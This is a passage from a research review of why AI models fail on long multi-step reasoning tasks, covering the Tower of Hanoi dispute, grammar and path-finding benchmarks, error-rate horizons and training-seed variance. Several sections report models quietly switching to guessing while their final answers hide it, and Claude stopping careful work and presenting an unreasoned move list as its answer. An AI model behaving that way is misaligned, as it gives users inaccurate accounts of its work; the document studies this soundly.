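- Some changes add a number to a variable's current value.
- Some changes swap the values of two variables.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on the first two versions. On the versions with additions or swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A few lines of code would solve any of these problems, so the models were probably not running code.

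The first two versions are long but shallow. When each change states a new value, the model only needs to look up the line with the last change to a variable. Additions and swaps depend on earlier values. The contrast shows that the newest models can read very long inputs but still lose track of values when each step depends on the ones before it.

Branching also matters. The if-then chains that small models followed for 128 steps are single sequences of rules. The logic problems of Al-Negheimish and colleagues use the same basic kind of inference, but a typical rule has two conditions, both of which the model must establish, so the number of facts to check can multiply with depth. By depth 22, a typical prompt is about 62,000 tokens long.

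On these problems, GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was similarly accurate until depth 12, then declined sharply. Most of the eight models were near chance beyond depth 10. Some failures occurred because the smaller Qwen3.5 models often ran out of output tokens before answering.

Accuracy sometimes depends more on the size of the structure a question is about than on the question's depth. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests models on questions about large networks of connected points. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 75% at depth 8 to 54% at depth 32. On another, depth had no consistent effect, but accuracy dropped sharply when the connected part of the network grew from size 100 to size 250.

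When deep tasks are posed as yes-or-no questions, models can fail by answering "no" almost every time. GPT-5.6 Sol did this at depths of 16 or more when *GraphNIAH* asked whether one point could be reached from another. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found the same tendency in several models. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of 100 provable statements and correctly rejected 91 of 100 unprovable ones. Because it gave nearly the same answer every time, its average accuracy was 47%, close to what random guessing would score. A model cannot tell a connection it has failed to find from one that does not exist, so it can get a yes-or-no question right after giving up the search.

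Wording can also move the limit. In StateBench, small models solved nearly every problem of the easiest kind when it was written in a format common in other tests, but they were close to chance when the same problems were written as changes to spreadsheet cells. The depth, values and correct answers were identical in both formats.

Whether a decline looks sudden depends on how the experimenter measures difficulty. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles of adjustable size. Accuracy often dropped by more than half beyond a size that differed from puzzle to puzzle. The team interprets these abrupt drops as a sign that the models rely on rough rules instead of a reliable procedure.

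The same pattern can appear even if the error rate per step stays constant, because deeper tasks have more steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles, the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 97% of puzzles with five disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

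## Do the collapses show failed reasoning or flaws in the tests?

The best-known dispute over why accuracy collapses also centred on the Tower of Hanoi. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported that reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, and concluded that the models had not developed "generalizable reasoning capabilities". Critics replied within days that the tests were at fault. Several of their objections were correct, but they explain less of the collapse than they first seemed to.

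### Four puzzles with the same pattern

The team used four puzzles whose size, n, they could increase without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there | 11 for n = 3 |
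| Blocks World | Rearrange two stacks of blocks into one | roughly proportional to n |

Each model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the moves in order. Each made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The main comparisons paired a reasoning model with a similar model that writes no long chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

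On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones.

The reasoning models also wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although most were far below their output limit. Output length fell most in o3-mini and less in Claude.

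Finally, the team put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models still collapsed at about the same size. This is good evidence in the case of the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm determines every move. It is weaker for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm in the prompt tries each legal move and backs up from dead ends, so a model that followed it perfectly would still have had to search a lot.

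### How many disks fit in the output?

A model can fail to complete a long answer simply because it runs out of tokens. Lawsen (2025) made this objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so the list of moves for n disks takes about 10 × (2^n − 1) tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
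|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out every move for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 13 disks. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) estimates 8 tokens per move, which still puts the list just over the limit. The reasoning before the answer also counts towards the limit, so a model that writes the full list once while thinking and again as its answer has room for at most 11 disks. Doubling the limit makes room for only one more disk.

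The objection is therefore right about the largest puzzles, and the revised Apple paper leaves out those with more than 12 disks. Khan and colleagues say that a limit near 13 disks matches the reported failures, but accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. The list of moves for eight disks takes 2,550 tokens, so a model could have written it out 25 times within its token limit.

Lawsen's first draft seemed to explain the earlier collapse too, because it assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step, which would have used up the allowance at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. In the corrected version, Lawsen puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks and accepts that most models failed well before it.

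The position of the errors is also evidence against the explanation that models simply run out of tokens. If that were the only problem, a model's moves would be correct up to the point where the text stopped. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first invalid move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten disks, it came around move 100 of 1,023.

### Small errors or a refusal to try?

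Khan and colleagues also argue that a collapse may just be rare mistakes adding up, and that the Apple paper does not compare its results with what a constant error rate would produce.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If it solved 95% of those puzzles, a constant error rate per move predicts that it would solve about 66% with eight disks and 18% with ten. Its actual accuracy was close to zero from eight disks onwards, so its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. Claude also sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. A constant error rate would put the first error at about the same move, on average, in both puzzles.

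Random choice of tokens was not the main cause either. Models normally pick each token partly at random, which could occasionally spoil a long list. But when Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, it did slightly worse and collapsed at eight disks instead of nine.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, repeated part of the experiment and offers a better explanation for some of the failures. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan (2025) reports that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the solution was too long to work out by hand. It then gave the correct algorithm and a wrong list of moves that it had not reasoned through. An early error in such a list shows little about how far the model could have got by working through the moves.

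Those answers were still wrong and useless to anyone who needed the moves. But they are evidence of when the model stops working carefully, not evidence that it cannot carry out the steps. Chan's observation starts at nine disks, so it does not explain the failures at eight.

### Puzzles with no solution

The strongest objection concerns River Crossing. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that n pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across. The Apple paper used a three-person boat for all its larger puzzles, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible. One reader of Chan's post thought wording in the appendix hinted at a bigger boat for those sizes, but the main text did not mention one.

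A score of zero on an impossible puzzle is meaningless, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with six or more pairs. The rest of their result still holds, because the models mostly failed on puzzles with three or more pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude's first invalid move came as early as the fourth.

Lawsen also suggests that models scored zero for correctly recognising that the larger puzzles were impossible. The reply gives no examples, and a model's claim that a puzzle is impossible is weak evidence that it has worked this out. Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini solvable River Crossing puzzles without tools, including one with five pairs and a boat for three. It solved only trivial cases and sometimes confidently declared a puzzle logically impossible.

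Success at River Crossing can be misleading too. Chan found that models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when the prompt used a traditional name for it, such as "missionaries and cannibals", instead of actors and agents. The models sometimes gave the right answer even though their reasoning had failed to reach it, which suggests they remembered a published solution.

Lawsen also points out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest can be far harder than finding one that works. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum". The objection is reasonable, but nobody in this exchange tested how much the original wording mattered.

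### A program in place of a list

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 completed the task with "very high accuracy", each using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there were too few trials for firm statistics.

The result shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out. The same few lines of code solve the puzzle for three disks or thirty, so writing the code takes no more steps as disks are added. The models may also have remembered the code, since the puzzle is a standard example in programming courses. How models perform when they can run their programs is a separate question.

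The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest, because both locate the difficulty in carrying out a long procedure, at least for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the algorithm did not help, which Chan attributes to the models already knowing it. The two sides disagree about whether failing to carry out the procedure counts as a failure of reasoning. Chan argues that a person who writes a script instead of listing 1,023 moves by hand has not shown an inability to reason. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models can execute logical steps themselves.

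Lawsen later described the reply as a joke, "intended as obvious satire" but apparently indistinguishable from work that many people try to pass off as legitimate (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). The news site The Decoder also reported Lawsen as saying that the text was full of errors. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, used this to dismiss the reply as an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But its objections may still be right, whatever its origin. The limit on River Crossing is a mathematical result, and anyone can check the arithmetic for 13 disks.

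### Collapse when the answer is short

Deep tasks that need only a short answer can test whether answer length alone explains the collapses. *RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), sets such a task using invented grammars. The model reads a set of rules and a string, and must say whether the rules can generate the string. For example, suppose S can become A B, A can become C D, and B can become E F, while C, D, E and F stand for the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72. Starting from S, these rules generate "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72".

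The team made 200 grammars, each with fewer than 500 rules for combining symbols, and tested eight models on strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing would score 50%. The best model, o3, scored 70.4%, the smaller reasoning model o4-mini scored 59.2%, and GPT-4.1 scored 53.9%. Accuracy fell quickly once strings were longer than 5 to 15 symbols, depending on the model, and every model was close to chance on the largest grammars.

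The standard method for this task takes about eight times as much work when the string doubles in length. But the amount of text that the GPT-4.1 and OpenAI reasoning models wrote peaked at roughly 10% of the limit and then fell as strings got longer. Petty and colleagues could read the reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models, and had GPT-5 classify each response. Near this peak, these models began to switch from applying the rules to guessing from features such as the string's length. The team calls this "quiet quitting" because the final yes or no doesn't show that the model guessed.

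The evidence is less direct for o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning is hidden. Their token use followed the same curve, so the team infers that they made the same switch. GPT-5's classification may also be too generous, since it can count a derivation that contains mistakes as rule-based.

A task with a short answer can still need long working. To check a string fully, a simple version of the standard method considers every stretch of the string and every place to cut that stretch in two. A string of 10 symbols has 165 such combinations, but one of 50 has 20,825. Comparing each of those 20,825 with 200 rules would take more than four million checks. A careful solver could skip most of them, but a model may still have had no realistic way to finish the longest strings. The amount of work explains the early decline less well, because that decline begins at lengths where much less work is needed.

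Models released after 2025 also fall back on one answer. In *GraphNIAH*, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and the Qwen3.5 models tended to answer "no" to nearly every deep question, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to answer "yes".

### Missed connections in large networks

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the output limit directly in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*. In their test, DeepRD, a model receives a list of one-way connections between numbered points and must find a path from a start to a goal. A path always exists, and the work of finding it grows only in proportion to the problem's size.

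DeepRD measures difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of outward search a solver needs before it can tell which first step is right. A single chain of 500 points has a lookahead of one, because there is never a choice. If the start has two long branches and only one leads to the goal, the solver may have to search far along them before it can choose. DeepRD has 2,220 examples, with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and up to 16 branches at the start.

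On an older test of the same kind, o3-mini had scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%, but its average lookahead was below two. On DeepRD, the reasoning models' accuracy dropped abruptly at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, and at lower lookaheads when there were more branches. The full o3 model, which the team tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, found 10% of the paths when there were two branches and none when there were more.

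The team also wrote the same networks as if-then statements and asked only for the next step of a proof. Although this answer was very short, the reasoning models collapsed earlier, at a lookahead of roughly 16 to 32. Their accuracy settled near one half with two branches and near one quarter with four, as expected from choosing a branch at random.

Rameshkumar and colleagues checked the recorded reason each response ended. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their length limits, and on the path-finding task their responses generally became shorter as lookahead increased. Models also failed on long single chains when the connections were listed in a jumbled order, but were almost perfect when the same connections were listed in path order. The answer was equally long in both cases, so its length cannot explain the difference.

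The team read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's responses that wrongly reported no path. In 15, the model had overlooked a necessary connection that was in the prompt. In five, it had missed one of the branches at the start, then searched the remaining connections consistently and concluded that the goal was out of reach. Of another 20 responses that gave an incorrect path, 16 included a connection that did not exist.

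### Why do models write less when problems get harder?

DeepSeek-R1's mistakes suggest that a model can give a shorter response without having given up. If it misses the right connection, it has fewer places left to search and can finish early. If a longer list makes each connection easier to overlook, harder problems will produce shorter searches. The error would then cause the drop in effort, rather than the reverse. The team read only 40 responses from one model, so this may not hold for others.

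Claude's behaviour on the Tower of Hanoi looks more like a response to limits, since it stated that the list would be too long. Its estimate was often too cautious, because nine disks need only about 5,110 tokens, well within its allowance. Chan regards the decision as good judgement but suggests that it may be a habit from training. Reinforcement learning mostly rewards models for solving mathematical problems and writing working code, and a model that works through hundreds of steps one by one will seldom do well at either. This explanation is plausible, but neither Chan nor the Apple team tested it.

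The GPT-4.1 models in *RELIC* switched from applying rules to guessing. That could be a trained habit, or the models may have been unable to keep track of a longer derivation. Token counts alone cannot show which explanation is right. An experimenter could change only the stated output limit, or prompt the model to continue after it stops. If accuracy recovered, that would show the model was able to do the work but had stopped too soon.

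Reduced effort therefore probably has several causes that differ between models and tasks. It does not explain every collapse, because some models made mistakes while still working through the problem.

### Ruling out flaws in the test

Four checks would remove most of the doubts in this dispute:

- Run a solver on every problem before testing, and discard any that have no solution.
- Calculate how many tokens a correct answer and its working need, and stop increasing the depth well before they reach the model's limit.
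- Ask for an answer that stays short at every depth but is hard to guess. In the hidden-formula test, for example, the model names three payload bits out of 220 possible sets.
- Record why each response ended, and count refusals, abbreviated lists and responses that ran out of room separately from completed wrong answers.

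## Which measurements separate a stable model from a brittle one?

A fair test can still mislead if it reports accuracy at only one depth. Suppose one model gets 2% of its steps wrong, however long the chain, while another's error rate grows in proportion to the step number, from 0.36% on step 1 to 3.6% on step 10. If neither model repairs its mistakes, both complete about 82% of ten-step chains correctly, so accuracy at depth 10 does not distinguish them.

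| Depth | Whole chain, constant error | Whole chain, rising error | Last step only, constant error | Last step only, rising error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95% | 98% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 82% | 82% | 98% | 96.4% |
| 20 | 67% | 46% | 98% | 92.8% |
| 30 | 55% | 18% | 98% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.7% | 98% | 82.0% |

The last two columns give next-step accuracy, the chance of getting the next step right when all earlier steps are correct. The model with rising error looks better at depth 5, but by depth 30 it completes a third as many chains as the other model.

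An experimenter can try to work out step error rates from whole-chain scores at several depths. Guo, Wu and Yiu did this in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) with puzzles in which a model must put up to 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. These scores fit a step error rate that starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, and a statistical test on 5,000 puzzles rejected a constant error rate.

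Such a fit is indirect evidence, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, because they never measured the error on a step whose history was correct. A mixture of easy and hard problems can also distort the curve. Suppose half the problems have a step error of 0.5% and the other half 5%. Average accuracy is then 77% at depth 10 and 43% at depth 50, whereas a single constant error rate that gave 77% at depth 10 would give 28% at depth 50. The hard problems fail early and the easy ones keep the average up, which could hide a rising error rate. Measuring next-step accuracy directly, at a large depth and with a correct history, avoids both issues.

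### When can a search make up for mistakes?

Next-step accuracy also determines how many attempts a model needs to recover from mistakes. With a next-step accuracy of γ and a checker that immediately flags wrong steps, a model needs 1/γ attempts per step on average, or T/γ for a chain of T steps. At γ = 0.5, a 100-step chain takes about 200 attempts. If the checker could judge only finished chains, and the model started over after each failure, it would need about 10^30 attempts at the whole chain.

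The number of attempts grows in proportion to depth only if γ stays above a fixed level. If γ started at 1 and halved every ten steps, a 100-step chain would take about 14,000 attempts and a 200-step chain about 15 million.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, build a theory of learning, the Diligent Learner, around this idea. Their version is more realistic because it does not assume that the learner finds out immediately whether each step was a good one. In many problems, a step can be logically valid and still not lead to a solution. They give the example of proving that no three positive whole numbers without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². A solver might first check whether each side is odd or even, and discover only after some work that this produces no contradiction, because a and b could both be odd. Looking at remainders after division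 by 3 does produce one.

Their model therefore explores one line of reasoning at a time and goes back when that line fails. The theory requires the model to propose a good next step with probability at least γ from almost any correct partial chain. The model must also be able to return to the last good step after following a wrong line for long enough.

Let T be a limit on the length of a chain and δ a small number that sets the acceptable risk of failure. The model may make up to B attempts at each step, where

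B = ln(T/δ) / γ, rounded up

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the search then succeeds with probability at least 1 − 4δ and meets at most (B − 1)(T − 1) dead ends. With T = 100 and δ = 0.01, success is at least 96% likely, and the limits are as follows:

| Next-step accuracy (γ) | Attempts allowed per step | Most dead ends possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 1,782 |
| 0.1 | 93 | 9,108 |
| 1/220 | 2,027 | 200,574 |

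Doubling T to 200 at γ = 0.5 raises the maximum number of dead ends to 3,781, slightly more than double. Each dead end can be many steps long, so the total text may grow faster than the number of dead ends, but not exponentially.

The theory makes demanding assumptions about checking. It assumes a validator that reliably recognises a correct finished solution. The basic proof also requires that the model return to the wrong place with a probability of at most γδ/(2T), which is one in 40,000 for the first row of the table. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that they can relax this limit when the model goes back too short a distance, which only adds some dead ends. Going back too far throws away good work and must remain rare.

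The hidden-formula test shows that a checker can be hard to supply. The scoring program already has the right term. A solver without it would have to test a proposed term against the 32 rows, which means first removing the effect of all the known terms. The models failed at this same calculation at large depths, so an unaided model could not reliably check its own proposals.

Retrying also helps only if a model has some chance of success on each problem. Opus 4.8 found 6 of 10 hidden terms at depth 15 without tools. It might have a 60% chance on every formula, so that repeated attempts would soon solve them all, or it might always solve the same six and never the other four. Average next-step accuracy is 0.6 in both cases, but the theory requires a minimum chance of success from nearly every correct partial chain. Giving the model each problem several times would distinguish the two cases.

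Finally, to count as stable, a model should keep γ clearly above chance, because random guessing can be enough to keep it above zero. With 220 possible terms, random guessing keeps γ at 1/220 at any formula depth, and a perfect checker would eventually pick out the right guess. Guessing is not enough in open-ended tasks such as writing a proof, because the number of possible next steps is practically unlimited.

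### How much of the history does a model use?

Koplow and colleagues also use accuracy on the hidden-formula test to estimate how many known terms a model uses. They compare the model with an ideal solver that makes no mistakes but sees only the first k of the g known terms. The effective prefix length, k*(g), is the k at which this solver matches the model's accuracy. If a model given 31 known terms is as accurate as an ideal solver given 28, its effective prefix length is 28.

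They then fit a straight line to k*(g) as g increases. A slope of 1 means the model seems to miss the same number of terms at every depth, and a slope below 1 means that number grows with depth. Without tools, the two Qwen models with 30 billion weights had slopes of 0.71 to 0.85, so they behaved as if they missed another 1.5 to 3 terms for every ten added to the formula. Each missing term halves the number of rows whose labels the solver can interpret, so this growth soon causes the model to fail. With tools, all four Qwen models had slopes between 0.96 and 1.08.

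The 4-billion-weight Thinking model is the exception that shows the limits of this measure. Its slope without tools was 1.04, which looks ideal, but its accuracy fell to chance. With only a few known terms, a solver can miss some and still find the answer, so the model's effective prefix length kept pace with g at shallow depths. From depth 15, it needed nearly all the terms and failed. The measure stops working once accuracy is at chance, because even an ideal solver would be guessing whether it had half the terms or none. The fitted line therefore depends mainly on the shallow results.

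The slope also does not measure the size of the gap. A model that always behaved as if it missed ten terms would have a slope of 1 but fail at every large depth. The slope is useful only alongside accuracy, and here it comes from just six depths between 0 and 31.

Effective prefix length expresses a model's error as a number of missing terms, whatever caused the error. A model that scores 28 on a 31-term problem may have ignored three terms, or it may have read all 31 and made a few arithmetic mistakes.

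### Checking the steps a model writes down

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning as a search in which intermediate results determine both the next step and when to stop. Final-answer accuracy cannot fully capture this search. When a task has exactly one correct state after each operation, a program can check the written steps as well as the final answer.

The simplest check is to find the first wrong step. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failed attempts first went wrong at step 17.7 on average for pointers, 8.5 for the grid and 4.3 for alliances. These averages understate how long the model can run before an error, because they leave out attempts without an error and no attempt lasted more than 50 steps. A model with a constant error rate of 1.3% per step, the benchmark's estimate for Claude on pointers, would make its first mistake at step 77 on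 average if it could continue indefinitely, but in the benchmark's mix of depths, its failed attempts would first go wrong at about step 16 on average.

On pointers, Claude went wrong at step 17.7 on average, which is close to what a constant error rate predicts. On alliances, the estimated error rate of 13.7% predicts an average of about step 6, but Claude went wrong sooner. A constant rate also fitted the accuracy scores well for pointers and poorly for alliances.

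Written steps can also show when a model reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct answers followed a faulty trace, but the share varied greatly between tasks. For Claude, it was 8% on pointers and 56% on alliances. Claude answered correctly in only 25 of 400 attempts at alliances, and only 11 of those answers did not follow a faulty trace. The benchmark's team examined 20 correct alliance answers that followed faulty traces and found no valid alternative reasoning in any of them. The alliance question concerns only one pair of agents, so a model can probably be wrong about other pairs, or guess, and still answer correctly.

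Guo and colleagues measure how much the states a model writes down overlap with the true ones. Suppose a model starts with ABCD and swaps the first two letters, then the middle two, then the last two. The true states are BACD, BCAD and BCDA. If the model writes BACD, BCAD and BDCA, two states appear in both lists and the lists contain four different states in total, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

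The program computes the true states by applying the model's own moves. A model that chose a hopeless route but tracked it perfectly would still have an overlap of 1, so the metric measures state tracking separately from planning. The average overlap fell from 0.83 at depth 5 to 0.45 at depth 20 and 0.04 at depth 50.

At depth 20, the models wrote down 59% of the true states, or about 12 states if their solutions were near the shortest possible length. At depth 50 they wrote down 7%, or three to four states on the same assumption. If the error rate depended only on the step number, they would have written down at least as many true states at depth 50 as at depth 20, because the early steps would have been just as reliable. Unless the solutions at depth 50 were more than three times the shortest length, something about deeper puzzles seems to have disrupted even the early steps. Claude 3.7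 Sonnet showed a similar pattern on the Tower of Hanoi, where its first error sometimes came earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

Trace checks require the model's written working, which many commercial reasoning models hide. A mistake in that working also does not always affect the answer, since the model may have reached the answer by a process it did not write down.

### A horizon depends on the success rate required

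A horizon sums up a model's reliability in a single depth, but that depth depends on how often the model has to succeed. For the two hypothetical models above, whole-chain accuracy first drops below each level at these depths:

| Required success rate | Constant error | Rising error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 12 | 11 |
| 50% | 35 | 19 |
| 10% | 114 | 35 |

The model with rising error is the better choice for someone who needs 95% reliability, and the other model is better for someone satisfied with 50%. A ranking based on a single reliability level would hide this difference.

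The effect is just as large for real models. Guo and colleagues report horizons of 19 to 31 steps at the 50% level for the twelve models they tested. GPT-4o's horizon is 22.3 steps at 50% but only about 2.4 at 95%. They warn that their estimates are sensitive to prompt format, so a horizon depends on the test as well as the model.

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 95% horizon gives some information about how errors grow. The ratio is about 13.5 for any constant error rate, and about 3.7 if the error rate starts near zero and rises in proportion to the step number. GPT-4o's ratio is 9.3, between the two, as its fitted combination of a fixed and a growing error implies.

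Some published horizons lie outside the range of tested depths. Claude's estimated step accuracy of 0.987 on pointers gives a 50% horizon of 53 steps under the usual formula, but *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* stops at 50. The narrow 95% interval for step accuracy, 0.985 to 0.989, corresponds to horizons from 46 to 63 steps. For alliances, the benchmark reports a horizon of 4.7 updates, although its shallowest test had five. Claude scored only 35% with five, so its true horizon there is probably shorter.

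### How many trials are enough?

Every accuracy score is an estimate from a limited number of trials. Koplow and colleagues report the uncertainty as Jeffreys intervals. The method starts with a standard assumed distribution of plausible accuracies and updates it with the results. After x correct answers in n trials, the updated distribution is Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½), and the interval contains its middle 95%. When there are no correct answers, the usual convention sets the lower end to zero.

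| Correct answers | 95% Jeffreys interval |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | about 30% to 85% |
| 60 of 100 | about 50% to 69% |
| 600 of 1,000 | about 57% to 63% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to about 2.5% |

The first row is Opus 4.8's unaided result at depth 15. With a checker and independent attempts, a model with 30% accuracy would need more than three attempts per step on average, and one with 85% accuracy would need fewer than two. Ten trials are enough to show that the model could do the task at this depth, but not how reliably.

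The last row shows Opus's result at depth 255. Its interval is far from the one at depth 15, which is good evidence that accuracy collapsed. However, the result cannot show whether Opus was guessing. Chance accuracy is 0.45%, which would need 220 attempts per step, but the data would also fit an accuracy of 2%, which would need only 50. About 250 failures in a row would be needed to bring the upper end of the interval down to 1%.

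Testing at deeper steps is often more efficient than running more trials. Suppose we compare the next-step accuracy of the two hypothetical models and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a conventional statistical test. This takes about 1,700 trials per model at step 10, where their accuracies are 98% and 96.4%, but only about 120 per model at step 30, where the gap is nearly nine percentage points.

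### The same training can produce different models

More trials reduce the uncertainty about one trained model, but not about the method that produced it. A number called the random seed determines the model's initial weights and, usually, the order of its training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can be equally accurate at lengths seen in training but differ greatly in accuracy at longer ones.

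In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of several sizes, using 200 seeds for each size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards and with markers to help them match up the digits. The team then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two separate groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

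If half the runs score close to 100% and half close to zero, the mean of about 50% suggests partial success, even though almost every run either works or fails. As models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained only one model at each size could see either smooth progress or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

The groups still appeared when Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the correct digits, a measure that changes smoothly as a model improves, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. Accuracy within the training range did not predict failure beyond it. In a counting task, every single-layer model was nearly perfect at length 30, the longest in training, and every one failed at length 60.

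Earlier work found the same instability when models added longer numbers. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports that some transformers added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, but that accuracy varied widely across ten runs with different seeds. The variation probably came from the starting weights and the order of the training data.

*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) varied only the starting weights, using five seeds. Its models learned addition with up to 16 digits and related tasks with up to 32. Accuracy on additions of up to 16 digits rose quickly and stayed stable. For 17 to 32 digits, accuracy differed greatly between seeds and fluctuated during training, so stopping a run slightly earlier or later could change the result.

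Five runs may be too few to reveal the problem. In one of the counting setups that Zhao, Qin and colleagues tested, about a quarter of runs failed to generalise. Five runs of such a setup would all succeed about 24% of the time, making the method look completely reliable. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford even five full training runs, so a test of a commercial model shows how that model performs but not whether the same training would work again.

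## Why does an easy step fail late in a long chain?

Adding two numbers is no harder on the hundredth turn of a task than on the first, yet models often do it less reliably. The simplest explanation is that a small, constant error rate compounds, because a longer chain has more steps that can fail. Another is that errors become more likely because the text the model reads contains its own earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Errors may also become more likely even after a flawless start, because attention, which sets how much weight a transformer gives each earlier token when predicting the next, no longer reliably picks out the current state.

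An experimenter who controls the history can tell these explanations apart, because they make different predictions about a late step:

| Explanation | After a correct history | After a history with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error | As accurate as an early step | No further change |
| Self-conditioning | As accurate as an early step | Less accurate |
| Attention loses the state | Less accurate | No further change |

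More than one of them can be true of the same model.

### What earlier mistakes do

Sinha and colleagues divide a task into knowledge, a plan and execution, and give the model the first two so that only execution can fail. In their running-total task, the knowledge is the list of words and their values, and the plan is the word named at each turn.

Models could look up numbers and add them almost perfectly when they did each task separately. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly over many turns. It declined faster when they also had to look up each number. The difficulty is therefore keeping the total while doing something else, rather than the arithmetic itself.

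To test for self-conditioning, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the previous total was wrongly given as 50 and the next word was worth 7, 57 counted as correct.

The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer in the history was correct, so a longer context alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased, which is direct evidence of self-conditioning.

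Larger models did better on long chains, but not when the history contained mistakes. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate as the team added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will also continue a pattern of mistakes, and that larger models are better at continuing patterns.

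*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) finds the same two effects in long written answers. Changing how much of the earlier text was correct changed later accuracy, and longer answers were less accurate even when the share of correct earlier statements stayed the same.

In the swap puzzles of Guo and colleagues, models made an error on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed an error. This is weaker evidence that one error causes another, because nobody altered the earlier steps. Errors would also cluster if some puzzles were harder than others.

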